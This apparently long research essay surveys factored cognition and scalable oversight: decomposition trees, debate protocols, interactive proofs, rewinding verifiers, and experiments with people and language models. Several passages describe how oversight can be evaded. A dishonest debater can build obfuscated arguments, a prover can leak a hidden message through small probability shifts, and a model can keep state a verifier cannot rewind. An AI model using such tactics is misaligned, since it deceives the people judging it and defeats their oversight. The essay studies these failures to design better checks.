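Supporters and critics of factored cognition have mostly argued about whether the tree can reach good answers, and less about how long it would take. In one online exchange, Christiano described amplification as a procedure that calls the model a bounded number of times, so a longer computation requires repeating it. The other participant had imagined a single operation that could run for any length of time, and the two agreed that they differed only in terminology. Christiano expected some problems to remain out of reach after a few repetitions. More repetitions would help only by supplying more computation and more information about the world.

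Christiano's wording is more useful for estimating elapsed time, however, because the number of repetitions gives the height of the tree, whereas a single operation with ten billion calls could be anything from a shallow tree to one long chain. The number of repetitions still doesn't show whether the calls at each level can run in parallel.

Rafael Harth argues that the purpose of decomposition is alignment rather than capability, since there would be more direct ways to train for capability. Once AI systems become too capable for people to judge their work, splitting the work reduces each judgement to something a person can handle. On this view, it matters little if a tree is wasteful or slow, provided the training signal is sound. Harth also excludes brute-force search from the ideal tree, because no trained model could imitate it. That exclusion would rule out the midpoint method for all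 but the smallest states, and with it the usual proof that trees reach PSPACE.

Harth's argument answers the complaint that trees are inefficient, but an overseer still needs a source for the signal. If the only sound way to judge a piece of work is a chain of 10,000 dependent steps, somebody must carry out the chain, find a way to check it, or do without the judgement. Harth identifies a step that nobody can split, which is solving the original problem given the answers to all the subquestions. He suggests asking how quickly this step gets harder as the problems do. If its difficulty grows quickly, adding levels to the tree will not help.

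Harth proposes that a good subproblem is one with a short solution. A chess player who spends an hour on a position may learn many things that are hard to summarise, but whether a particular move is good can be answered in three words. One commenter offered a counterexample. If a task is to compute two long strings and combine them digit by digit, the intermediate answers are long, yet the split is natural. Harth replied that the *output* could be split in half instead, and conceded that the principle might need revising. The same commenter observed that a worker could make an hour's progress and pass a complete description of it to the next worker, which would also count as dividing the problem. This kind of relay is a fallback for problems that have no short subanswers.

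Another commenter doubts that separated workers can replace one mind that has everything in view. The commenter pictures understanding as a very large number of small routines, each waiting for a cue. A programmer can safely assume that code runs the same way on two operating systems because encountering a file path or a system library reminds them of the exceptions. Similarly, someone in a team meeting may sit silently until a colleague suggests an idea that this person tried last week. The commenter argues that factored cognition is like presenting a report and then leaving the room. Harth agreed that this is a problem but thought that it might be solvable.

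The processes of Chandra and colleagues leave the room in this sense, and part of what they lose is a matter of how many questions must be asked. Suppose 100 workers have each produced a short finding. A coordinator can catch every case where one finding bears on another by sending out all 4,950 pairs at once and asking whether each pair is related. Checking all groups of three takes 161,700 questions. But if a problem becomes visible only when someone considers twenty findings together, there are about 5 × 10^20 groups to check, and a person who remembers all 100 findings has a large advantage. The objection is therefore strongest where the relevant connections are hard to predict and involve many findings at once, or where the findings are too long to pass around. How often that happens is an empirical question, which trials with people can address better than theorems.

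### Problems of human size

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a human review has a fixed and fairly small size, so the distinction between P and NC largely doesn't matter in practice. A method whose depth is the fifth power of log n counts as fast, but for 1,000 items that is about 100,000 steps, and a simple chain of 1,000 would finish sooner. Conversely, if a P-complete problem has only 30 dependent steps in the case at hand, a relay of ten-minute tasks takes five hours and doesn't need to be flattened.

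The counts for particular trees, by contrast, hold at the sizes given. The midpoint method needs 34 billion questions to follow 32 shuffles of 64 items. Asking about one cell at a time takes 3.5 billion questions for 20 steps of a Turing machine. Some lower bounds also hold at specific sizes. For example, Huseynzade's result on following a chain through tables gives the exact number of entries a team must read, for tables of any size.

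These figures suggest that a designer can test a proposed split by estimating the longest chain of dependent tasks, how much each worker must know about the earlier ones, and how often separate branches will repeat the same work. If the chain is short, the tree is workable, whatever complexity theory implies about larger cases. If the chain is long but little information passes along it, each worker can prepare for everything the previous one might pass on. If the chain is long and a lot of information passes along it, the relay is the only general method, and 10,000 ten-minute tasks would take 69 days without a break.

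## Checking a long computation faster than carrying it out

Reviewers who have a trace of a computation can check all its steps at once, even if the problem has no fast parallel method. For example, circuit evaluation is P-complete, but if an AI system has evaluated a circuit of 1,048,576 (2^20) gates and written down the value of every gate, one worker per gate can check them all in a single round. Combining the verdicts in pairs takes another 20 rounds.

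The steps of a computation's trace can be checked in parallel whenever each step uses only a few earlier results, as in the grid that records a Turing machine's run. This is consistent with the belief that P differs from NC, because the trace already contains the intermediate results that a fast parallel algorithm would have to compute.

Parallel checking shortens the wait but not the work. If each check took a person ten minutes, a million of them would take about 175,000 hours. The obvious economy is to check a random sample, but that fails if the trace contains a single mistake. Here is the start of the toy time-lock puzzle, which squares numbers modulo 253, and a version with one mistake:

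```
correct:      2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9  → 81  → 236 → 36  → 31
one mistake:  2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 10 → 100 → 133 → 232 → 188
```

The final value is wrong, but seven of the eight squarings in the second chain are correct, because every value after 10 follows correctly from the one before. In a chain of 1,048,576 steps with one such mistake, a reviewer who checks 1,000 steps at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 50% chance requires checking half the chain. Sampling works only when a wrong answer requires many mistakes. If at least 1% of the steps had to be wrong, 300 random checks would find a wrong step about 95% of the time.

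### Settling a dispute by bisection

A second AI system can show the reviewer where to look. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a debate in which one system, the prover, claims that a computation ends in a certain state, and another, the challenger, disputes this. The prover states what the computation had reached halfway through, and the challenger picks the half that contains the mistake. They do the same with that half, and so on, until a single step is left for the judge to check. If the prover defends the faulty chain above, the debate takes three rounds:

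| Round | Squarings in dispute | Prover's midpoint | Correct value | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 10 | 9 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 16 | 16 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The judge squares 3, gets 9 instead of 10, and rejects the claim. When a false claim about a stretch is split in half, at least one of the two resulting claims is false, so a challenger who knows the correct values can keep choosing a false one until a single false step remains. If the original claim is true, an honest prover gives correct midpoints, and the judge finds a correct step whichever halves the challenger chooses.

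A debate over 1,048,576 steps takes 20 rounds. In the tree of midpoint questions, separate workers had to try every possible midpoint and examine both halves. In a debate, the prover supplies the midpoint and the challenger chooses the half, so they follow a single path down the tree.

Cutting the disputed stretch into more parts reduces the number of rounds, but the prover then has to write out more intermediate states:

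| Parts per round | Rounds | States written out in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 32 | 4 | 124 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 |

With 1,024 parts, the challenger must compare 1,023 states with the correct ones in each of the two rounds. The judge also has more to read, unless the rules let the judge look up only the two states on either side of the disputed part. Software can read thousands of states and exchange 20 messages quickly, so the choice matters mainly when a person must take part in every round.

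The last row of the table is close to another protocol in the same paper. The prover writes out the whole trace, the challenger names one step, and the judge checks that step against the few earlier entries it uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow cross-examination here, so the judge can look up single entries without reading the rest, and the debaters can question separate copies of each other. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

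### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits a judge has to read, which is at most log₂ s + 3 for a circuit with s gates. One debater writes out the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates, this comes to 23 bits.

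The same paper adapts the Karchmer–Wigderson game to debate. The debaters choose the path down the circuit, and the judge reads one bit per level plus one bit of the input. For the circuit with 1,000 levels, the judge reads 1,001 bits and the debate takes about 1,000 messages. Writing out the trace removes this dependence on depth, because the challenger has to point to only one place in it.

When all n input bits matter, no method lets a judge read many fewer than log₂ n of them. If the judge reads q bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, all possible debates together can lead to fewer than 2^q positions in the input. So the minimum for a million-bit input is 20, and letting the judge choose at random lowers it by at most about three. The paper concludes that around 20 queries are enough for such an input, however hard the problem is, but 20 is only the lower bound. The upper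 bound depends on the size of the circuit, and would be 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates.

A debate can be long even when the judge makes few queries, because the query count covers only what the judge reads. For hard problems in PSPACE, the debaters may exchange polynomially many messages before the judge looks at any of them. The theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists computationally limited debaters and tests with real language models among its open problems.

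### Proofs without an opponent

Debate depends on one of the two systems arguing for the truth. Interactive proofs do not have this requirement. A single untrusted prover answers questions from a verifier, which has much less computing power and chooses some of the questions at random.

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed such a proof for circuits whose wiring follows a short rule. It uses polynomials to spread mistakes. Take the 1,000 gate values on one level of a circuit and find the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through them, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime of about a billion. Changing even one value gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 999 points. A random point therefore reveals the change with a probability of about 99.9999%. (The actual protocol uses polynomials in several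 variables, for which a similar rule holds.)

The verifier cannot compute the polynomial's value at that point without knowing all the gates, so the prover supplies the value. The two then exchange messages that reduce this claim to one about a single point on the level below. At the bottom, the claim is about the circuit's input, so the verifier can check it directly.

Each level takes about 20 rounds if it has 1,000 gates. A circuit with 1,000 such levels therefore needs about 20,000 rounds, and a chain of a million levels would need about 20 million, which is more than the chain has steps. Because the number of rounds grows in proportion to the depth of the computation, the method gives little help with the long, narrow computations that are hardest to parallelise.

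Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum later found proofs with a constant number of rounds for computations that use little memory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier's time in the best such proofs grows with the square of the memory used, while the judge's time in the bisection debate grows linearly.

Cryptography can also remove the dependence on depth. The prover encodes the entire trace so that one mistake affects a large part of the encoding, then sends the verifier a short hash of it. The hash commits the prover to the encoding, and the verifier asks to see a few random parts. Blockchains already use such proofs, many of which are a single short message. The proofs are secure only if a cheating prover cannot break the hash function.

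### Short proofs for delay functions

Repeated squaring has an especially simple proof. A delay function is a computation meant to take a fixed number of consecutive steps, and a *verifiable* delay function comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly. In 2018, Krzysztof Pietrzak found a way to prove repeated squaring by bisection without a challenger. The prover gives the value at the midpoint, and the verifier merges the claims about the two halves into one, because there is no challenger to say which half is false.

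Suppose the prover claims, as in the faulty chain, that eight squarings take 2 to 188, and gives 10 as the midpoint. This splits the claim into two, that four squarings take 2 to 10 and that four squarings take 10 to 188. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, raises the numbers in the first claim to that power, and multiplies them by the corresponding numbers in the second. The starting values give 2³ × 10 = 80, and the final values give 10³ × 188, which is 21 modulo 253. The merged claim, that four squarings take 80 to 21, is still false because they actually take 80 to 179.

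If both halves are true, the merged claim is also true, because squaring a product gives the product of the squares. A prover who knew the random number in advance could make errors in the two halves cancel, so the verifier chooses it only after seeing the midpoint. With a suitable modulus and large random numbers, merging almost never turns a false claim into a true one. Each merger halves the number of squarings, so 47 midpoints are enough for the 80 trillion squarings of Rivest's 1999 puzzle. A hash function can replace the verifier's random choices, which reduces the exchange to one message. In the same year, Benjamin Wesolowski found a proof that is a single number however long the chain is, but it relies on the prover not knowing the secret primes.

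These proofs use an algebraic property of squaring to combine two halves of a computation by multiplication. A reviewer cannot combine two halves of a safety argument this way, so a general review needs either a challenger or a formal description of every step.

### When the steps are human judgements

Steps in a review often have no formal description. For example, nobody can write down a circuit that computes whether a medical study has a serious flaw. Theorists treat such a judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives answers but can't be inspected. The polynomial method cannot handle oracles because it needs a formula for every gate, but debate can, because the judge can ask a person about the disputed step.

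Because people also disagree with one another and change their minds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version for judgements that are partly random. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study. It has to estimate the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in that study, for example 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

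The number of human judgements the judge needs depends on how much small differences in judgement can affect the outcome. The theorem limits this effect with a number K. If no individual judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed is proportional to K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

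When K is fixed, this number does not grow with the length of the computation, but it is enormous in the protocol as written. Even for K = 1, the judge has to detect a difference of 1/600 in a probability, and the stated formula gives about 20 million samples. The proof was not meant to find the smallest workable number, but the result shows that a constant number of samples can still be very large. Once training is over, the proposal involves no human raters. People would trust the prover's output as long as the trained challenger raised no objection.

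A debate can have effects beyond producing a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a prover that wins honestly enough but uses its freedom to convey other information. In their example, the prover establishes that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, although it was not asked to determine the cause.

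In this model, the prover shifts each reported probability slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message. A shift below about 1/(2,400K) hardly affects its chance of winning, but information about the message still accumulates. For a shift of Δ and T reports, this information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until most of the message has been revealed. With K = 1 and the largest shift this result covers, revealing most of the message takes several million reports, ignoring constant factors. Long debates therefore offer more room for such influence than short ones.

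As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to the average error over a run of recent reports. Their theorem implies that a window of 256 reports is long enough to catch shifts of that size. A shift ten times smaller needs a window 100 times longer, and the judge must estimate the correct probability for every report in the window. The check is designed to detect steady shifts of this kind and may not reveal a clever choice of evidence.

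### Robust computations and rewinding

Some researchers want to handle human judgements without trusting either of two debaters, but *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this is impossible in general. If the answer depends on every one of a million judgements, a single prover can lie about any of them, so the verifier has to check them all.

They therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that the answer stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. A false answer then requires many false judgements, so random checks can find one. In their proofs that need no cryptography, the number of rounds still grows with circuit depth and, if some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, with the number of layers of such questions. With cryptography, a constant number of rounds is enough.

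*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on depth without cryptography, by using overseers' ability to return software to an earlier state. The verifier saves the AI model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model cannot adapt its second answer to the first question, because it has no record of that question. This commits the model to one version of its encoded trace, as the cryptographic fingerprint did.

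For a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates, their theorem gives these bounds, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the number of rounds:

- The verifier makes about 1/ε checks of human judgements and does work proportional to n + m + 1/ε.
- The exchange takes a number of rounds proportional to log(n + m + S).
- The prover's work is proportional to the size of the whole computation, plus about 1/ε.
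- The verifier first has to process the circuit once, which takes time roughly proportional to its size, but can reuse the result for other inputs.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. A small classifier that saw only six pixels of an image at a time stood in for the human judge. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of six pixels and reported whether most of the answers supported a given digit. As the number of selections grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. Reversing the result would have required changing about 30% of the answers, so this many random checks reduced the chance of accepting a false result to less than one in a trillion.

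At the largest size, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, while direct computation took 16. Below about seven million selections, the verifier was slower than direct computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation, but each question was only a table look-up, and the overhead would be relatively smaller with a judge that took longer to answer.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not need their protocol, because anyone could estimate the majority by sampling about 80 answers without a prover. They also chose images for which the result was robust. A majority vote is easy to parallelise, so the experiment provides little evidence about long chains of dependent judgements, where one wrong answer may change every later question.

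The theorem also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore. If an AI agent has access to files, the internet or other agents, the overseer would have to restore all of these too, or cut off the agent's access to them.

### What checking still requires

None of these methods shortens the original computation. If an AI system needs a week of consecutive steps to reach a decision, a debate about the decision cannot begin until the week is over. The challenger can run the same computation alongside the prover, so it need not add another week. If the prover publishes a full trace, copies of the challenger can also divide up the trace and look for mistakes in parallel.

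The trace must also consist of steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe this as a key limitation of their debates, which cover only computations that people could have checked by reading the whole trace with great care. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the reasoning that people can judge may be far too long for the AI system to write, even when its own reasoning is short.

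In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano observed that experts can be justifiably confident in many answers for which they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson can check step by step. Their confidence may come from experience with similar cases, which a single chain of steps doesn't capture. An AI model trained on a large amount of data may have the same difficulty.

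### Flaws that neither side can find

If the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters can try splitting a claim into smaller claims and following only one branch. The challenger then has to know which branch is false. Suppose a 2,048-bit number n is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest prover claims that n is prime, arguing that no number from 2 to the square root of n divides it. Both sides can run a fast test showing that n is not prime, so both know that the argument is wrong somewhere.

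The prover splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but to identify it, the challenger must know which half contains the smaller prime. Repeating this for smaller and smaller ranges would amount to factoring n, which no published method can do at this size on ordinary computers. A challenger who guesses will almost certainly reach a number that does not divide n after 1,024 halvings, and the judge will see a correct step. A debate with a full trace avoids this problem because the prover would have to write out about 2^1,024 divisions.

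Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They did not expect the factoring example to defeat debate, since an honest debater might convince the judge that such an argument is suspicious. They were more concerned by debates between people on physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. For every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to build a false argument whose flaw was hard to locate.

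The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough such choices, the debater has probably assumed several useful falsehoods without knowing which ones.

Honest arguments did not look very different from dishonest ones. Two partial examples already had 20 or 30 claims, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to favour the honest side. If each of 30 independent claims has a 99% chance of being correct, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a false conclusion required many flaws. Random checks of a trace work under either of these conditions too.

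*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. It replaces the challenger with an estimator, who gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one and gain little, because the estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points.

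The main theorem guarantees that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with not too much more computing power can hold its own on average. An honest prover can win as well, but only with an argument that is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. The measure of stability is a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, for example, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects even true ones. (An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected.)

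Long chains do badly by this measure. Halving a trace of 1,048,576 steps gives 20 levels, and both halves must be correct at each level, so ρ is 2. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2^21, or about one in two million, and the estimator has to be accurate enough to make such a small reward meaningful. In the theorem, the estimator's computation grows with the square of the required accuracy, which gives a factor of about four trillion. Splitting each claim into more parts would reduce the number of levels, but the computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence. For a chain in which every step has to hold, writing out the million steps and letting a challenger point to the wrong one takes less work.

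## Experiments with people working on separated pieces

Theorems about trees and relays assume that every worker does a small task perfectly and reports exactly what the next one needs. They cannot show how much people lose when they hand work over, or whether people can find a good way to split a question that nobody has split before. A few trials with people bear on these questions. Some used chains, in which each person took over where the previous one had stopped. These test whether progress carries over from one person to the next. Others used trees, in which each person saw one question and little else. These test whether people can reason well without seeing the whole problem.

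### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a relay that Ought ran from September to November 2018, in which volunteers took turns at programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and a code editor, and the next player continued from both. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. Goldhaber and Evans thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

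The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weaker evidence against relays than it seems, because each puzzle got an average of only 72 minutes, which one person might have needed anyway. Ought (2018) reported that December that only 25 puzzles had at least five turns. The other 15 therefore got at most 40 minutes each, and some of the failures may be puzzles that people stopped working on. One unsolved puzzle ended with an answer that was wrong only in the eighth decimal place, and one of the solved puzzles took only three turns.

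The longest chain had 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. The players had to count the numbers below a certain limit that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program kept a record of which digits had appeared, but one faulty line left out the first digit, so it would miss 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. The bug was still there when the last player stopped.

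Ten minutes was too short for each player to absorb the code and notes. A lone programmer could easily have written the same line, but would have had more time to read the code around it. The length of the chain is probably not to blame, since every extra player was another chance to notice the mistake.

A player who commented on the post remembered the same difficulty. Some puzzles came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and in a few cases reading the notes took the whole turn. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

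Better notes might have helped. Players began to label their notes and cross out dead ends, and some spent their turns tidying up. According to Ought, people needed several attempts to learn that the group does better when each player makes a small contribution and leaves things in good order for the next, but most volunteers played only a few times. Some could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and no comparison group tried to solve them that way. Goldhaber wrote in the comments that the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the failures, and that not much could be concluded about the larger question.

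### Revising earlier work or starting afresh

An earlier experiment with crowd workers is useful here because it had a comparison group, although its tasks were much easier. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them two to five cents per task. Some worked in chains, where they saw what earlier workers had produced, while others worked in parallel groups, where everyone did the same task alone. Nobody could take part in both versions for the same item.

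| Task | Workers per group | Chains | Parallel groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a picture (30 pictures) | 6 | final description rated 7.9 out of 10 | 7.4 |
| Suggest five names for a company (6 companies) | 6 | average name rated 6.4 out of 10 | 6.2 |
| Read heavily blurred text (12 passages) | 16 | 65% of words correct | 62% |

The chains' picture descriptions scored half a point higher in quality, mainly because they were longer, averaging 336 characters compared with 241 for descriptions written in parallel. Workers in both groups spent about three and a half minutes each, so a chain of six took at least 21 minutes of writing, while six people starting together could finish in about three and a half. Both methods also needed votes to pick the best description.

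For company names, the chains produced better names on average, but the parallel groups produced the best name for four of the six companies. People who saw earlier suggestions tended to stay close to them. In one chain, the first worker used the word "chat" in all five names for an online chat company, and so did the next two. The first three workers in the parallel group used it in only three of their fifteen names.

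With the blurred text, the difference between people working in chains and people working alone could easily be chance. One chain got stuck at 30% accuracy because the early guesses were wrong but made some sense together, so later workers kept them. Several people working alone read the same passage almost perfectly. Passing guesses from one worker to the next caused the failure here, which is a reason to let some reviewers start without seeing others' verdicts.

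Every worker in this experiment attempted the whole task, so the results concern revision rather than splitting a job that is too big for one person. Little and colleagues had hoped that the blurred text would be too hard for anyone to read alone, but it wasn't.

### Trees of short questions

Ought also tried trees in 2018, using its own software, Mosaic. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants saw one question or subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or ask further subquestions.

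Ought estimated that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split into separate pieces. Even if those hours are total working time, ten people sharing the work perfectly would need 6 to 12 minutes, so splitting these questions saved no time. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to the one-hour limit and was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time.

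People worked frantically under the 90-second limit, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This still keeps the pieces separate, but failures are less likely to result from haste.

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work of producing answers to splitting up the work of judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that judging an answer is often easier than finding one and that the trees for producing answers had become extremely large. In the new trials, a judge had to decide which of two experts was giving the honest answer to a question about a music review. Both experts had read the review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could read no more than 650 characters and ask up to six questions. For each question, the experts again gave competing answers,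 and a different judge chose between them in the same way. The judges could be sure only that quotations from the review were accurate.

These trees also became large. One had only 42 subquestions but ran for more than two months without reaching an answer. In that time 22 people completed 195 assignments, or about three a day, so most of the two months was probably spent waiting for someone to be available. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to follow, much like the single path followed in debates that halve a disputed computation.

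Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected participants to discover good ways of questioning the experts by playing repeatedly, but many of their tactics depended on the rules of the game or on music reviews. Splitting a question well took skill, for Ought's own staff as well as for the participants.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next trial, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), no longer required judges to think of questions. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and at least four people judged every step. Ought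 accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

Judges of a main claim were told to assume that its subclaims were true, so people could judge all the steps at the same time, like the entries in a trace. A long chain of dependent steps therefore did not cause any failures in this trial.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
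| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Ought also chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each row. Two other rules for the largest trees gave only 55% and 59%. The four-point gain from adding subclaims could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 2,000 trees of each kind, and the trial had about 50.

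The largest trees had 4.2 steps on average, and every step had to pass. If steps passed independently, a pass rate of about 81% per step would be enough to explain why only 10 of the 24 true claims got through.

Ought then examined the nine claims that one rule had wrongly accepted. In eight of these cases, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, single steps were too complicated. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The activists were actually immature adults, and remarks throughout the review made this clear to anyone who read all of it. But the quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, and no single quotation of 200 characters was enough to correct that impression.

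This loss of context supports the objection that separated workers miss what becomes clear only when someone considers many details together. The same rule also rejected 12 true claims, eight of them largely because the expert had built the tree badly. More careful experts could fix that without changing the method.

The sample also favoured the method in some ways, since Ought's employees chose claims that suited small trees, and many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so they may have known more than they were supposed to. Ought hoped eventually to show that trees of five levels do better than trees of two. But it had already ended these experiments at the end of 2019, and went on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. One reader commented on Evans's announcement of the results, asking what had happened and what it implied for this approach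 to alignment. The published trials are too small and too shallow to answer the second question.

### Summarising whole books

The largest of these trees was used to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary remained, usually three levels up. To train the model, people wrote summaries for individual nodes or chose the better of two.

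This saved the overseers a great deal of time. Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours and summarizing it took over an hour more, together more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree.

The summaries were mostly poor. For each of 40 popular books from 2020, two people read the whole book and rated the summaries. The best model's summaries were on average much worse than those written by people, and just over 5% of them scored 6 out of 7. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual tasks within the tree, because they accumulated mistakes from every level.

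Another reason, besides height, was that people who judged a higher-level summary compared it only with the summaries below it, not with the book, so they couldn't catch errors made further down. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let them consult the original text, but chose the simpler design, partly because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

Other errors came from lost context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Summarizing in stages also made slow developments harder to capture. For a 120,000-token book, the passage summaries could total at most about 25,600 tokens, the next level about 3,800, and the final summary 384. A growing resentment that shows in small details throughout a novel can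 disappear in the first stage, because no single detail is important enough to include in the summary of its passage.

To reduce such errors, the model also read the summaries of earlier passages when it summarised a new one. Wu and colleagues had found early on that this helped. It restored some of the lost context but removed most of the parallelism, because the 200 passages now had to be summarised in order. The computation therefore had a depth of about 200, although the tree was only three levels high.

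Telling the workers what to look for is another way to restore context. In a small test, Wu and colleagues used the finished summaries to answer 100 questions about books and films, and judged that 10 could be answered correctly. When they showed the model the question at every node, the number rose to 29, but this required running the whole tree again for each question. Some of the missing context was the purpose of reading each piece, which a short instruction can supply.

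Nobody had people work through the same tree, and GPT-3 could not read a whole book for comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by splitting from the harm done by the model's weakness. Later models can read a novel at once, so they do not need this tree.

### When the plan has to change

The program cut up the novels before anyone knew which passages mattered. Work on crowdsourcing suggests that a fixed plan is a problem for people too. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) studied 22 workers in six teams, each with a preset workflow for a complicated web development project. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often kept them from adapting when the work didn't go as planned. These case studies show how such plans fail, but don't measure how often they do.

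Preset plans can also save time. In one comparison, teams of designers and programmers who followed a plan with managed handoffs needed about half the working time of teams that organised themselves. Such plans suit jobs whose stages are familiar. Crowd workers wrote better short stories when they could stop, choose a new overall goal and split it into new tasks than when each worker just improved the previous draft.

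Reviewers of an unfamiliar AI system will probably have to revise their plan as well, because an early finding may show that they are asking the wrong questions. Each revision has to wait for the findings that prompt it, so a review whose plan changes four times has at least five stages in sequence, even if hundreds of people can share the work within each one.

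## Experiments with language models: longer reasoning against more parallel reasoning

The trials with people were small, and most had no comparison group. Language models allow tighter comparisons, because a researcher can have the same model write the same total amount of text as either one long chain of reasoning or many short ones. Researchers can also test a theory with these experiments, because the depth of a model's computation depends on how it produces its answer.

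### How deep a language model's computation is

Most current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers that process every token of the input at once. During one pass, a result can affect another only by moving up through the layers. A model with 100 layers therefore has about 100 stages of dependent work per pass, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

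Theorists place such a pass in TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size whose depth stays constant as the input grows. These circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ lies near the bottom of NC. It includes multiplying two long numbers, but probably not computing the combined effect of a long sequence of shuffles of five items. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass.

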